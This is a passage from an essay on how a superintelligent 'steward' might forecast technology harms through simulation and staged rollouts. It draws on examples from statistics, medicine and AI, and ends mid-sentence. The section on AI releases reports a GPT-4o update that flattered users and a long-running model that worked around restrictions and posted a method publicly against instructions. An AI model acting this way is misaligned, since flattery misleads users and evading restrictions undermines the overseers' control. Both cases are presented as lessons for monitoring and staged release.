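A simulation that finds no harm supports a conclusion such as "the chance of disaster is one in a billion". Ord and colleagues point out that this is the chance of disaster *if the argument is sound*. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | ¬*A*) P(¬*A*).

Suppose a report's estimate of P(*X* | *A*) is one in a billion. Its reasoning looks excellent, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand too. The first term is then about 10⁻⁹ and the second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total chance of disaster is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the reasoning is flawed.

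One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals give. Their best example is a safety analysis for the Brookhaven collider, which put the risk from one kind of dangerous particle below two in a billion for each year of operation, but needed around thirty steps to reach that figure. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed.

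The analysis did have a flaw. It relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies through billions of years of natural collisions. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare survival is, so our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Their corrected estimate was still tiny, below one in a trillion a year, but by then the collider had been running for five years on a faulty argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. By the formula above, we can learn almost nothing about the actual risk from such a figure, because no human argument is nearly that reliable.

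The weak point in the formula is P(*X* | ¬*A*), the probability of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows its value. Critics have also complained that the reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this is safe either. The reply is that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. That reply works for pencils, but not for a new technology with a known way of doing harm. Somebody then has to estimate the probability from how similar technologies have behaved, and there may be none if the technology is truly new.

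According to Ord and colleagues, a sound argument needs an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations. A steward could eliminate nearly all mistakes in calculation by having software check each step, and it could improve its models by comparing them with more data. It would improve its theories least, because a theory can fit every observation so far and still omit a phenomenon such as radioactivity.

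Several independent arguments are much safer than one. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, both will be flawed only once in a million cases. But a single steward would produce both arguments, and a blind spot that led to a flaw in one could easily lead to a flaw in the other. If the second is flawed in half the cases where the first is, the chance that both are flawed is one in two thousand. Since small risks add up over many technologies, a steward that accepted its own simulations without question could badly underestimate the danger to the order.

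### Small details and coarse descriptions

Even with a correct theory, a forecaster may not know the starting conditions precisely enough. In a chaotic system an initial error *ε* grows roughly as *ε*e^(*λt*), where *λ* is the rate at which errors grow. If the largest tolerable error is *Δ*, the forecast remains useful until

*t* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*ε*).

Better instruments help only a little, because the length of a useful forecast grows with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds about twenty days of useful forecast, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds about forty.

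Another obstacle can arise even when a system's rules are simple and its starting state is perfectly known. A forecaster can use a formula to find an idealized planet's position on any future date without working through the dates in between. Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* that many systems have no such shortcut. He calls them computationally irreducible, meaning that a forecaster has to go through almost as many steps as the system itself to learn what it will do.

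Irreducibility rules out shortcuts, but a fast computer can still work through the steps sooner than the world does. Simulating every atom in a city, however, would take so many steps that the computer, itself made of atoms, would have to be far larger than the city or run far slower. So the steward would have to use a simplified model, which might not give the right answer.

A simulation can often forecast a system's overall behavior without predicting what each part will do. An office contains about 10²⁵ air molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that nobody could predict the path of any of them beyond a few collisions. Yet a cheap thermometer and a little physics are enough to forecast the temperature. Traffic engineers likewise forecast congestion without knowing where any particular driver is going.

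Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether simpler rules could predict the behaviour of the 256 simplest cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that are 0 or 1, and at every step each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and its two neighbours'. The physicists grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a simpler rule that would govern the blocks. Running the original and then simplifying the result had to give exactly the same answer as simplifying first and then running the simpler rule.

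They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If one groups its cells in threes and counts a block as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow the simpler rule 128, in which solid stretches of 1s shrink away. They also found a predictable description of rule 110, which mathematicians have proved can perform any computation and which is therefore irreducible.

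That last result is less impressive than it sounds, as Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge. The description depends on a five-cell pattern that rule 110 can never produce, so the pattern is always absent after the first step. The forecast is always right but useless. For sixteen rules they found no simpler description, and they could not tell whether none exists or whether they had run out of computing power. A steward would face the same difficulty with societies. Some coarse description will probably be predictable, but it may leave out what the steward wants to know. A model that correctly forecast average incomes in 1950 could have missed the gradual harm that lead was doing to children's intelligence.

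In other cases the coarse facts themselves depend on luck. In Arthur's model, a small early lead decides which technology wins, so averaging over buyers does not remove the uncertainty. More computing power lets the steward simulate the process thousands of times and find each technology's chance of winning, which turns ignorance into ordinary risk. The steward could also give the better technology the early lead, so authority may be more useful than foresight in dealing with this source of hidden effects.

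### A forecaster inside its own forecast

The steward is part of the world whose future it is trying to predict. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that any such forecaster faces limits that do not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of its computer. In his model of prediction, a scientist sets up a computer, asks a yes-or-no question about the world, and reads the answer. All of these are physical things in the same universe, so the question may be about the answer itself.

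*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) explains that the proofs build on the liar paradox. The device could be asked whether its answer to this very question will be "no". "Yes" would be wrong because the device did not answer "no", and "no" would be wrong because it did. In Wolpert's terms, a correct device would need an answer *Y* that equals its own opposite, −*Y*. For every device, there is therefore at least one question about the universe that it cannot answer correctly. Wolpert concludes that, in a limited sense, Laplace was wrong to think that complete knowledge of the present would allow someone to predict the future without error. He also proves related limits for devices that control things.

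A steward that can't answer every possible question could still answer every question about smog correctly. The limit matters in practice when people hear a forecast and react to it. Suppose 80 per cent of people would adopt a new device if the steward published no forecast, but a forecast puts some of them off. If the steward announces that a share *p* will adopt, the share who actually do is 0.8 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of 80 per cent would then be wrong, because only 40 per cent would adopt, but a forecast of 53 per cent would be about right.

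The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever people's reaction changes smoothly with the number announced. If their reaction changes suddenly, there may be none. For example, if everyone wants the device only when the steward says it will stay rare, any public forecast is false. There can also be several self-consistent forecasts, particularly when a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A steward that chose which one to publish would be deciding the outcome as well as predicting it. It could avoid these problems by keeping its forecasts secret, but then nobody could check them.

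### Discoveries that people have yet to make

Karl Popper thought that invention put history beyond prediction altogether. He gave the argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, and *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post, sets out its steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
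3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper was targeting theories such as Marxism, but as Mises Wire notes, his argument is meant to refute any view that claims to predict the course of history. The argument depends on its second premise, which Popper defended on the grounds that we "cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could describe next year's discovery in full would already have made it. He also argued more formally that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

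Popper's argument leaves a good deal of room for forecasting. People can predict that batteries will become cheaper without knowing which material will make them so. The argument also applies only to a predictor's own discoveries. A chess champion can often foresee what a beginner will notice in three moves' time, because the champion has noticed it already. A steward far more capable than any human scientist might likewise foresee what human science as a whole would discover, by searching for the uses of a new technology before people did. It still could not predict its own future discoveries, and over a very long time that limit would matter more and more.

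The defence works only if the steward makes the discoveries inside its simulation and keeps the dangerous ones to itself. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a small-scale example of the problem. Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a program that designed medicines while avoiding toxic ones, and set it to look for toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new compounds that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, but they had to produce a list of possible weapons to find out what the technology could do.

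A steward that reviewed every technology this way would accumulate such lists. A thief, or a faulty copy of the steward, could then use in a day what would have taken human researchers decades to find. The steward could delete the details and keep only the verdict, but even a verdict is a clue, because knowing that something can be done makes it easier to do, as the history of nuclear weapons suggests. Citizens also could not easily judge whether a refusal was justified, because the steward would be hiding the evidence. Forbidding dangerous knowledge has drawbacks of its own, and here the steward would also hold the knowledge it forbade.

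Combinations with future technologies seem even harder to simulate at first. A thousand technologies make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The total number of groups of all sizes doubles with each new technology, so no increase in computing power can keep up for long.

Authority again makes the task easier, because a steward that controls what people build can wait until a second technology arrives and check the two together. It does not have to foresee every future combination when it approves the first. If a thousand technologies already exist, a new one adds only a thousand pairs to check. The engineers of 1923 could not have tested leaded petrol against catalytic converters, because converters did not yet exist for cars, but by 1970 engineers could easily establish that lead ruined them.

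If a steward waits, one of the two technologies will already be entrenched. Governments phased out leaded petrol to make way for the catalytic converter, but it took decades. They might have given up the converter instead if the damage from combining the two had been less obvious or the oil companies had been stronger. If a steward always kept the established technology and rejected the new one, its early approvals would gradually determine its later ones.

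### Experiments on people from the present

A forecast of a technology's uses, especially its later ones, depends on how people will behave. In *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), the behavioural scientists Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon start from Collingridge's dilemma and propose studying this behaviour directly, through experiments in which volunteers encounter a mock-up of a technology that does not exist yet. The experimenters would assign volunteers at random to different versions of the future and measure what they do.

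Some methods are simple, such as having volunteers read a description or try a fake app with recommendations supposedly from an AI chocolate maker. Others are more elaborate. In one experiment, people took orders from a robot boss that blinked automatically while researchers watching through cameras made its decisions. Crews have also lived in habitats built to imitate a base on Mars. The best-known example is the three scientists' own work on self-driving cars. They found that people wanted the cars to save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy ones that protected their passengers. Their online Moral Machine then collected more than 40 million decisions about unavoidable accidents from people worldwide, well before such cars were common.

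Rahwan and colleagues name three threats to the method. Volunteers may not behave as real users would. The mock-up may differ from what engineers eventually build. About twenty years ago, for example, researchers asked people how they felt about improving their minds with nanotechnology, which then developed in other directions. Society may also change in the meantime, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept robots as carers.

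A steward could deal with the second threat, since it decides what engineers build. The other two are harder, and they exclude many topics, as Rahwan and colleagues' advice on choosing topics shows. They recommend studying technologies that already exist as small prototypes and have moderate effects that appear within the span of an experiment. They think one could study which traits parents would select in an embryo, but that the stigma later attached to rejected traits would be much harder to study. Treatments that extended life by centuries would change too much at once. A steward that wanted its order to last would care most about such delayed or sweeping effects.

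### How well AI imitates people

Replacing the volunteers with AI would remove the limit on time, since a simulated decade need not last a decade. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, became the standard early study of how closely language models can imitate real people. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for two hours. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a large social survey as that person would.

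The models matched people's answers about 69 per cent of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's main score of 0.85. Models given only a person's age, sex, race and politics scored 0.71, so the interviews helped. In games played for money, where people had to act instead of giving opinions, the corresponding score for the interview-based models was 0.66.

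Also in 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments involving about 105,000 Americans. Its predictions of the 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects. The predictions were at least as good for unpublished experiments, so memorization alone cannot explain them. GPT-4 tended to exaggerate the size of the effects.

Later tests showed that the accuracy of such simulations depends heavily on the question. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng and colleagues built a "twin" of each volunteer from answers to more than 500 questions, then compared twins and humans in 19 new studies. The twins' answers were about 75 per cent accurate, but models given only a person's demographic details were just as accurate. The correlation between a twin's answers and its human's was only about 0.2. So the twins captured what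 people in general tend to say much better than how one person differs from another.

In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants more accurately than nearly all of the specialized theories psychologists had built for each task. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues then gave it a memory test outside the range of those experiments. It recalled 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. A model can match human choices closely in familiar tasks without sharing the limits that produce them, and a new technology is likely to test those limits.

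It is unclear how far bigger models will solve this. In *SimBench* (2025), Tiancheng Hu and colleagues compared models' answers with human answers in 20 datasets and found that scores rose steadily with model size. The best model at the time scored about 41 out of 100, where zero is no better than treating every answer as equally likely. Letting a model reason for longer did not help. Today's models are considerably more capable than any of those tested, so they should score higher.

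More basically, each of these tests compares a model with answers people have already given, and no such answers exist for a device that shares moods, because nobody has lived with one for twenty years. A closer test would be to train a model only on texts written before some past technology, then ask it to predict how that technology would change people's lives. If a model trained on texts from before the Model T went on sale in 1908 predicted commuting and suburbs, that would be a much better reason to trust simulation than another good score on a survey.

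### The price of detail

A steward that did not trust models trained on human behaviour could simulate brains instead. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated how much computation this would take. He assumed that simulating a brain takes between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, multiplied this by 100 billion human lives of 50 years each, and arrived at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations for the entire mental history of humankind. His inputs multiply to about ten times as much, but this hardly affects his point. He thought that a computer with the mass of a planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so it could run the whole simulation in a few millionths of a second.

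Present hardware is very far from that. Simulating a million people for thirty years would take between 10²⁹ and 10³² operations on Bostrom's assumptions. A data centre with a million AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need between three and three thousand years. The steward would also want many runs, with and without the technology, to separate the technology's effects from chance.

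Bostrom's figures also cover only the minds. He was asking whether we might be living in a simulation, so he could assume that its makers would simplify the surroundings wherever nobody was looking closely. A steward could not simplify them this way. To learn about smog, for example, it would need simulated air that behaved like real air even when nobody in the simulation was studying it.

The moral objection to simulation may be more serious than the expense of the hardware. If a detailed simulation of a person is itself a person, the steward's experiments would harm the people it simulated. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this "mind crime". Philosophers disagree about how likely such a simulation is to be conscious. Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of, so an accurate simulation of a brain would feel what the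 brain feels. John Searle objected that simulating a brain need not produce a mind, just as simulating a storm does not make anybody wet. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical structure of a system, and implies that an ordinary digital computer would have almost none, whatever program it ran. Nobody knows how to settle this by experiment, since a good simulation of a person would report being conscious whether or not it was.

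Even a modest probability that simulated people are conscious implies a large amount of expected suffering. A thousand runs with a million people for thirty years each would contain 30 billion years of simulated life. If there is a 10 per cent chance that these people are conscious, and they spend 1 per cent of their time in serious suffering, evaluating one technology would cause an expected 30 million years of serious suffering. That might still be justified to prevent something like leaded petrol, but it would be hard to justify for a new kind of telephone.

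Simulating people in less detail might reduce their suffering, but it makes the forecasts worse in the cases that matter. A statistical model of behaviour takes fairly little computing power and probably feels nothing, and it works as long as the future resembles the data. For conditions that nobody has lived in, the steward needs a model of *why* people behave as they do, including their memories, moods and limits, because only the causes carry over to the new situation. The more closely the model reproduces those causes, the stronger the reason to think it reproduces the feelings too. Some of the harms a steward would most want to foresee, such as loneliness or despair, are feelings. The steward should stop adding detail when one more improvement would cause as much expected suffering as the better forecast would prevent, but both quantities are hard to estimate.

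The steward could soften the trade-off in several ways. It could use crude models to screen out most proposals and save detailed runs for the few doubtful ones. If a technology mainly affected one part of a person, such as the systems that govern sleep, it could simulate only that part. It could also end a run at the first sign of serious distress, which would catch quick harms but miss those that take decades to appear. It would still have to decide what to do with the simulated people afterwards, since deleting them might amount to killing them, and keeping them would use computing power indefinitely.

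Consent is the hardest of these problems. A volunteer could agree in advance to let the steward copy them into a simulation, but the copy might change its mind. To be able to withdraw, the copy would have to know it was in a simulation, and people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently. Participants in a real-world trial face a milder form of this problem, since they know about the trial and can usually leave it. A real-world trial is also subject to laws of nature that nobody has discovered yet, which a simulation could leave out.

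## What a staged rollout can and cannot reveal

A steward that does not trust its simulations could let a few people try a technology, then more as evidence accumulates. The aim is to find harmful effects while the technology is still easy to withdraw. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) recommends this gradual introduction when forecasting is inadequate, and traces the idea to Popper and to Collingridge's later work.

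### Four stages and a rule for stopping

The steward would begin with a contained test, in a laboratory or with a few volunteers, to look for quick and severe harm. Next, a small group would use the technology in everyday life. Then a whole region would adopt it while similar regions went without. Finally, the steward would allow it everywhere and keep watching. The steward would expose more people only after the previous stage had gone well, so a harm that appears quickly would hurt few people.

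Drug regulators already work this way. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives typical figures for each phase:

| Phase | People | Length | Drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safe doses, immediate side effects | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2: side effects, early signs of benefit | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
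| 3: benefit, less common side effects | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |
| 4: safety in ordinary use | Several thousand | After approval | |

Multiplying the shares shows that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter the first phase get through the third.

Before they see any results, experimenters have to decide what would make them stop a trial. If they check for a difference five times during the trial and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14 per cent. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes several stopping boundaries that correct for this. With five equally spaced checks, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary stops a trial at the first check only for a difference that chance would produce about once in 200,000 trials. By the last check, the threshold is close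 to the usual one in twenty.

Rules for stopping a trial because of harm can be looser. *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment* describes a British trial of drugs to prevent blood clots, in which an independent committee can stop the trial at any time if it sees avoidable harm, without meeting a statistical threshold. A separate steering committee then endorses the decision. Under *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, researchers should state beforehand who will see interim results and who will make the final decision to stop. A steward that invented a technology, tested it and judged the results would remove this separation of roles.

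### What release has revealed about AI models

AI developers also release their models in stages, and two cases at OpenAI show what the later stages can add. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The rollout took two days. The fault was clear two days later, and the company began restoring the old version the day after that.

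OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the full release reached far more people than the small trial. A larger trial would not have helped much, because the company was measuring approval, and flattery raised that score. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy.

The second case went better. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The company first let a limited group of its own staff use the model under monitoring, and found that it sometimes worked around restrictions in ways that earlier tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that follows a whole course of work instead of checking single actions. When it replayed a small set of the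 earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. The limited release revealed the problem because staff were using the model for long, real tasks, which the earlier tests had not imitated well.

### How long a clean record has to be

Both faults appeared within weeks and were common enough to notice. Rarer harms need many more people. Suppose that each person in a trial has a chance *p* of suffering some harm. The chance that *n* people all escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95 per cent standard, a clean trial excludes any *p* that would make such a result less than 5 per cent likely. The bound is therefore where

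(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well when *n* is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when many were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths.

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) applies the same arithmetic to drugs for long-term use. If 100 patients take a drug for a year without a serious side effect, the true rate is probably no more than 3 per cent. Under the guideline, about 1,500 people are expected to take such a drug before approval. If none of them had a serious side effect, the true rate would probably be no more than one in 500. Trials are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than one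 patient in 1,000.

That standard is too loose for a technology that everybody will use. Among a billion users, a harm that struck one in 10,000 each year would hurt 100,000 people a year. To rule out a harm that frequent, the steward needs 30,000 person-years of use without a case (3/*n* = 1/10,000). A technology with a third of that risk has only a 37 per cent chance of going that long without one. After one case, the steward would need about 47,000 person-years in total to reach the same bound.

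Detecting a harm takes far more observation if it looks like something that happens anyway. Suppose a disease already strikes ten people in 10,000 each year and the technology raises this to eleven. Some users would get the disease even without the technology, so the steward has to compare users with non-users. By the standard formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase requires about 1.6 million person-years in each group.

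A well-informed steward could reply that it already has relevant knowledge before a trial begins. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that existing knowledge is especially valuable when a trial has recorded no events, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". If what the steward knows about similar technologies is worth 20,000 person-years without an event, a trial needs to supply only the other 10,000. The same article warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. A steward that treated 3/*n* as its best estimate would rate a harmless invention as dangerous only because few people had tried it. The reply works for a new battery that resembles a hundred old ones, but not for a device without close precedents, such as one that lets people share moods.

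Experience with approved drugs suggests that trials of ordinary size leave much undiscovered. According to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), Joseph Ross of Yale and colleagues followed 222 new medicines that the FDA had approved between 2001 and 2010. New safety problems led to withdrawals, prominent warnings or public notices for 32 per cent of them, and the median time from approval to the first such action was 4.2 years. Only three of the 123 actions were withdrawals, so most of the problems the trials had missed could be handled by changing how doctors used a medicine. This supports continued monitoring after approval.

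### Harms that take a generation

A steward could collect 30,000 person-years of data by following 30,000 people for one year or 1,000 people for thirty. The rule of three gives the same result for both because it assumes that the risk is the same every year, but only the thirty-year study could reveal a harm that takes more than a year to appear.

From 1940 to 1971 doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1966 a few young women were diagnosed with a tumour that doctors had previously seen only after the menopause. Medical Xpress (2018) recounts that two Boston doctors, Arthur Herbst and Robert Scully, interviewed the patients' mothers, and that one mother wondered about a drug she had taken in pregnancy. Seven of the first eight mothers had taken DES. The drug had harmed the mothers' unborn children, and the harm took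 about fifteen to twenty years to appear.

The cancer was also rare. Researchers followed 4,500 exposed daughters from 1978 to 1992, and three developed it, according to the National Cancer Institute. That is about one case in 21,000 person-years, so a trial of 30,000 person-years would have had roughly a one in four chance of seeing none, even if it had covered the right ages. Doctors noticed the first cases only because the tumour was almost unknown in young women. The same study found no increase in other cancers, but the fact sheet *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) and Cancer* lists fertility problems and a raised risk of breast cancer among the daughters.

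A staged rollout would still have prevented most of this damage by testing whether DES worked. In 1953 a controlled trial in Chicago with about 1,600 women found that DES did not prevent miscarriages. A rule that stopped any technology without a proven benefit would have ended the drug's use thirteen years before the first tumours came to light. But many harmful technologies do work, as leaded petrol did, and a test of benefit would not stop them.

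A superintelligent steward might design a trial in one second and analyse the results in another, but if a harm appears twenty years after exposure, people still have to live through those twenty years before the trial can reveal it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but that fields that rely on slow experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less. It compares the effect on human decisions to a century of ordinary progress with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

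If invention runs ten times faster and a trial still takes 20 years, 200 years' worth of invention at the old pace will be in trials at any moment. The backlog need not grow, because the steward could finish trials as fast as it started them. But with 1,000 inventions a year and 30,000 people in each trial, 600 million people would be taking part at once. Inventions that depend on one another would take longer still. If the steward tested five generations of a technology and began each trial only after the previous one had ended, the fifth would reach the public after a century.

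### Effects that need a crowd

A small rollout can miss effects that appear only when many people use a technology. One car in an empty valley does not make smog, for example, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that societies put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started to clean them up. A small rollout can also miss effects on prices, norms and networks, because each person's result depends on what everyone else is doing.

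A small trial can even give the wrong sign for an effect. The economist Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested this in a study, published in 2013, of a French programme that helped young graduates look for work. Across 235 local areas, they varied the share of eligible jobseekers offered help, from none to all. Those offered help found stable jobs sooner than neighbours who were not, but partly at those neighbours' expense, especially where jobs were scarce. In a trial inside a single town, the neighbours' losses would have looked like part of the programme's success, because they widened the gap between the two groups. The researchers could detect the losses because they also had areas where nobody was offered help.

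The steward's regional stage could copy this design, which would reveal effects that can arise within a single region. Facebook spread in roughly this way, opening at one American college after another from 2004. In 2022, Luca Braghieri and colleagues used the order of the openings to show that students' mental health worsened after the site arrived. The effect could appear at a single college because each college was a nearly complete social network. The college openings could not have shown how Facebook would affect newspapers or elections once billions of people had joined. Nobody had planned the openings as a trial, and the result was published eighteen years after the first one.

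In the last stage, the whole society adopts the device, so no region remains for comparison. If trust between strangers then falls, the cause may be the device or anything else that changed in those years. *Editors' Overview* summarises a related point by the philosopher Peter Kroes, that the idea of control in a scientific experiment loses its usual meaning when the experiment studies a system of people and machines.

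### Leaks

A trial limits harm only if the technology stays inside it. In 1957 African honeybee queens escaped with their swarms from an experimental apiary in Brazil, where scientists were trying to breed a better bee for the tropics. The bees' aggressive descendants reached Texas in 1990.

Ideas can escape even during an internal test. While OpenAI was testing its long-running model internally, the model posted an improved method for training small language models to a public site, despite instructions to report only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries in a public competition cite the method, and another company's AI model submitted one of them. This leak did no obvious damage, but a method for making a dangerous organism would have spread just as fast.

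Leaks also distort the measurements. If 30 per cent of the comparison group gets the technology, the difference between the groups shrinks to 70 per cent of its true size. The number of people needed to detect a difference is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so the steward would need about twice as many. If it did not know about the leak, it would conclude that the technology was safer than it is.

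### Combinations

People use many technologies at once, and some harms arise only when two are used together. A hundred technologies make 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs, and testing each pair separately for 30,000 person-years would take nearly 150 million person-years. The antihistamine terfenadine, which went on sale in the United States in 1985, was safe for most people because the liver quickly converted it into something harmless. Certain antifungal drugs and antibiotics block that conversion, and patients who took one of them with terfenadine could suffer fatal heart rhythm disturbances. Terfenadine left the American market in 1998. OpenAI suspects a similar interaction in the GPT-4o update, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

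A single trial can test many combinations of technologies at once. Suppose 120,000 people take part for a year, and a separate coin toss decides whether each person gets each of 100 technologies. About a quarter of them will have any given pair, so each of the 4,950 pairs gets about 30,000 person-years of use. Doubling the number of participants does the same for all 161,700 groups of three. This works only for things that individuals adopt separately, such as medicines or personal devices, and only for harms that appear within the year. Each participant would also be using about fifty experimental technologies, so if some fell ill, the steward might struggle to work out which combination caused it.

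Knowing the mechanisms also reduces the number of pairs that need testing. Once pharmacologists knew which liver enzyme terfenadine depended on, they could check new drugs against that enzyme instead of against every other drug. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways two technologies can interact through human habits.

### Four ways to shorten the wait

The steward could measure an early sign of a disease, called a biomarker, instead of waiting for the disease itself. This works when research has already established that the sign predicts the disease, but it can fail badly otherwise. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known sign of danger. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died within about ten months, against 26 of 743 on the placebo. To trust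 a biomarker for a new kind of harm, the steward would need at least one long study that followed people from the sign to the harm. Later trials of similar technologies could then be short, so biomarkers save the most time for familiar harms.

Accelerated ageing can also reveal some slow harms early, but not others. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed with each ten degrees of warming, so engineers can imitate twenty years of wear on a plastic part by heating it forty degrees above normal for fifteen months, but they cannot speed up a childhood this way. Mice grow old in two or three years and can provide useful warnings. In 1938, for example, a French researcher reported that synthetic oestrogen caused breast tumours in mice. The European Medicines Agency guideline treats animal evidence of late harm as a reason for longer or larger human trials, which seems the right use of it.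 Mouse studies can't reveal much about loneliness or the quality of an election.

Staging the rollout by separate settlements would better limit leaks and better capture effects on norms and local prices. Something like this happened by accident in a Canadian town that researchers called Notel, which had no television reception until 1973. The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and colleagues studied the town before television came and again two years later, and compared it with two towns that already had television. Children in Notel became more aggressive, both verbally and physically. But Notel was only one town, and some other change there might explain the increase.

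By the rule of three, a steward would need many such places. If the feared harm is the breakdown of a community, the sample size is the number of communities, not the number of people in them. If thirty settlements all survive, the failure rate could still be as high as 10 per cent, and lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take 300 surviving settlements. The settlements would also have to be isolated enough to prevent leaks, yet trade and travel enough to resemble the rest of the order. Adding settlements would not reveal harms that take decades to appear any sooner, because the inhabitants would still age at the usual rate.

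Total monitoring looks like the steward's best advantage. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI systems that search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that users became more upset, then judge whether the chatbot did something wrong. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. The AI judges also found faults that users seemed not to have noticed. More capable judges did better, so a superintelligent steward that watched everybody should do better still.

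With such monitoring, a steward with complete medical records could have connected the tumours to DES after the first few cases, without depending on a mother's remark. That would have saved up to five years, from 1966 to 1971. It could not have found the tumours in 1950, because they did not exist yet. Checking many outcomes also produces false alarms. A steward that checked 10,000 outcomes at the usual 5 per cent significance level would find about 500 apparent effects of a technology that had none, and a stricter level requires a larger trial to detect the same effects.

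### What a trial costs the people in it

Waiting can also harm people. The three phases before a drug's approval take roughly two to seven years. If a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, a twenty-year trial that withheld it from everyone else would result in up to 200,000 preventable deaths. Ending a trial early when the benefit is clear reduces this loss, but it also ends the comparison that might have revealed a late harm. How to balance the two depends on whether the harm could be undone, and so does the best pace of adoption.

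The participants bear the other side of the risk. In medicine they give informed consent, and some engineering ethicists have proposed the same for new technologies. Van de Poel thinks that this rarely works. It is hard to identify everyone whom a technology might affect, and a requirement that all of them agree would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to others. Nor can anyone inform people of a risk that nobody knows about. He starts instead from four principles of medical ethics and derives sixteen conditions:

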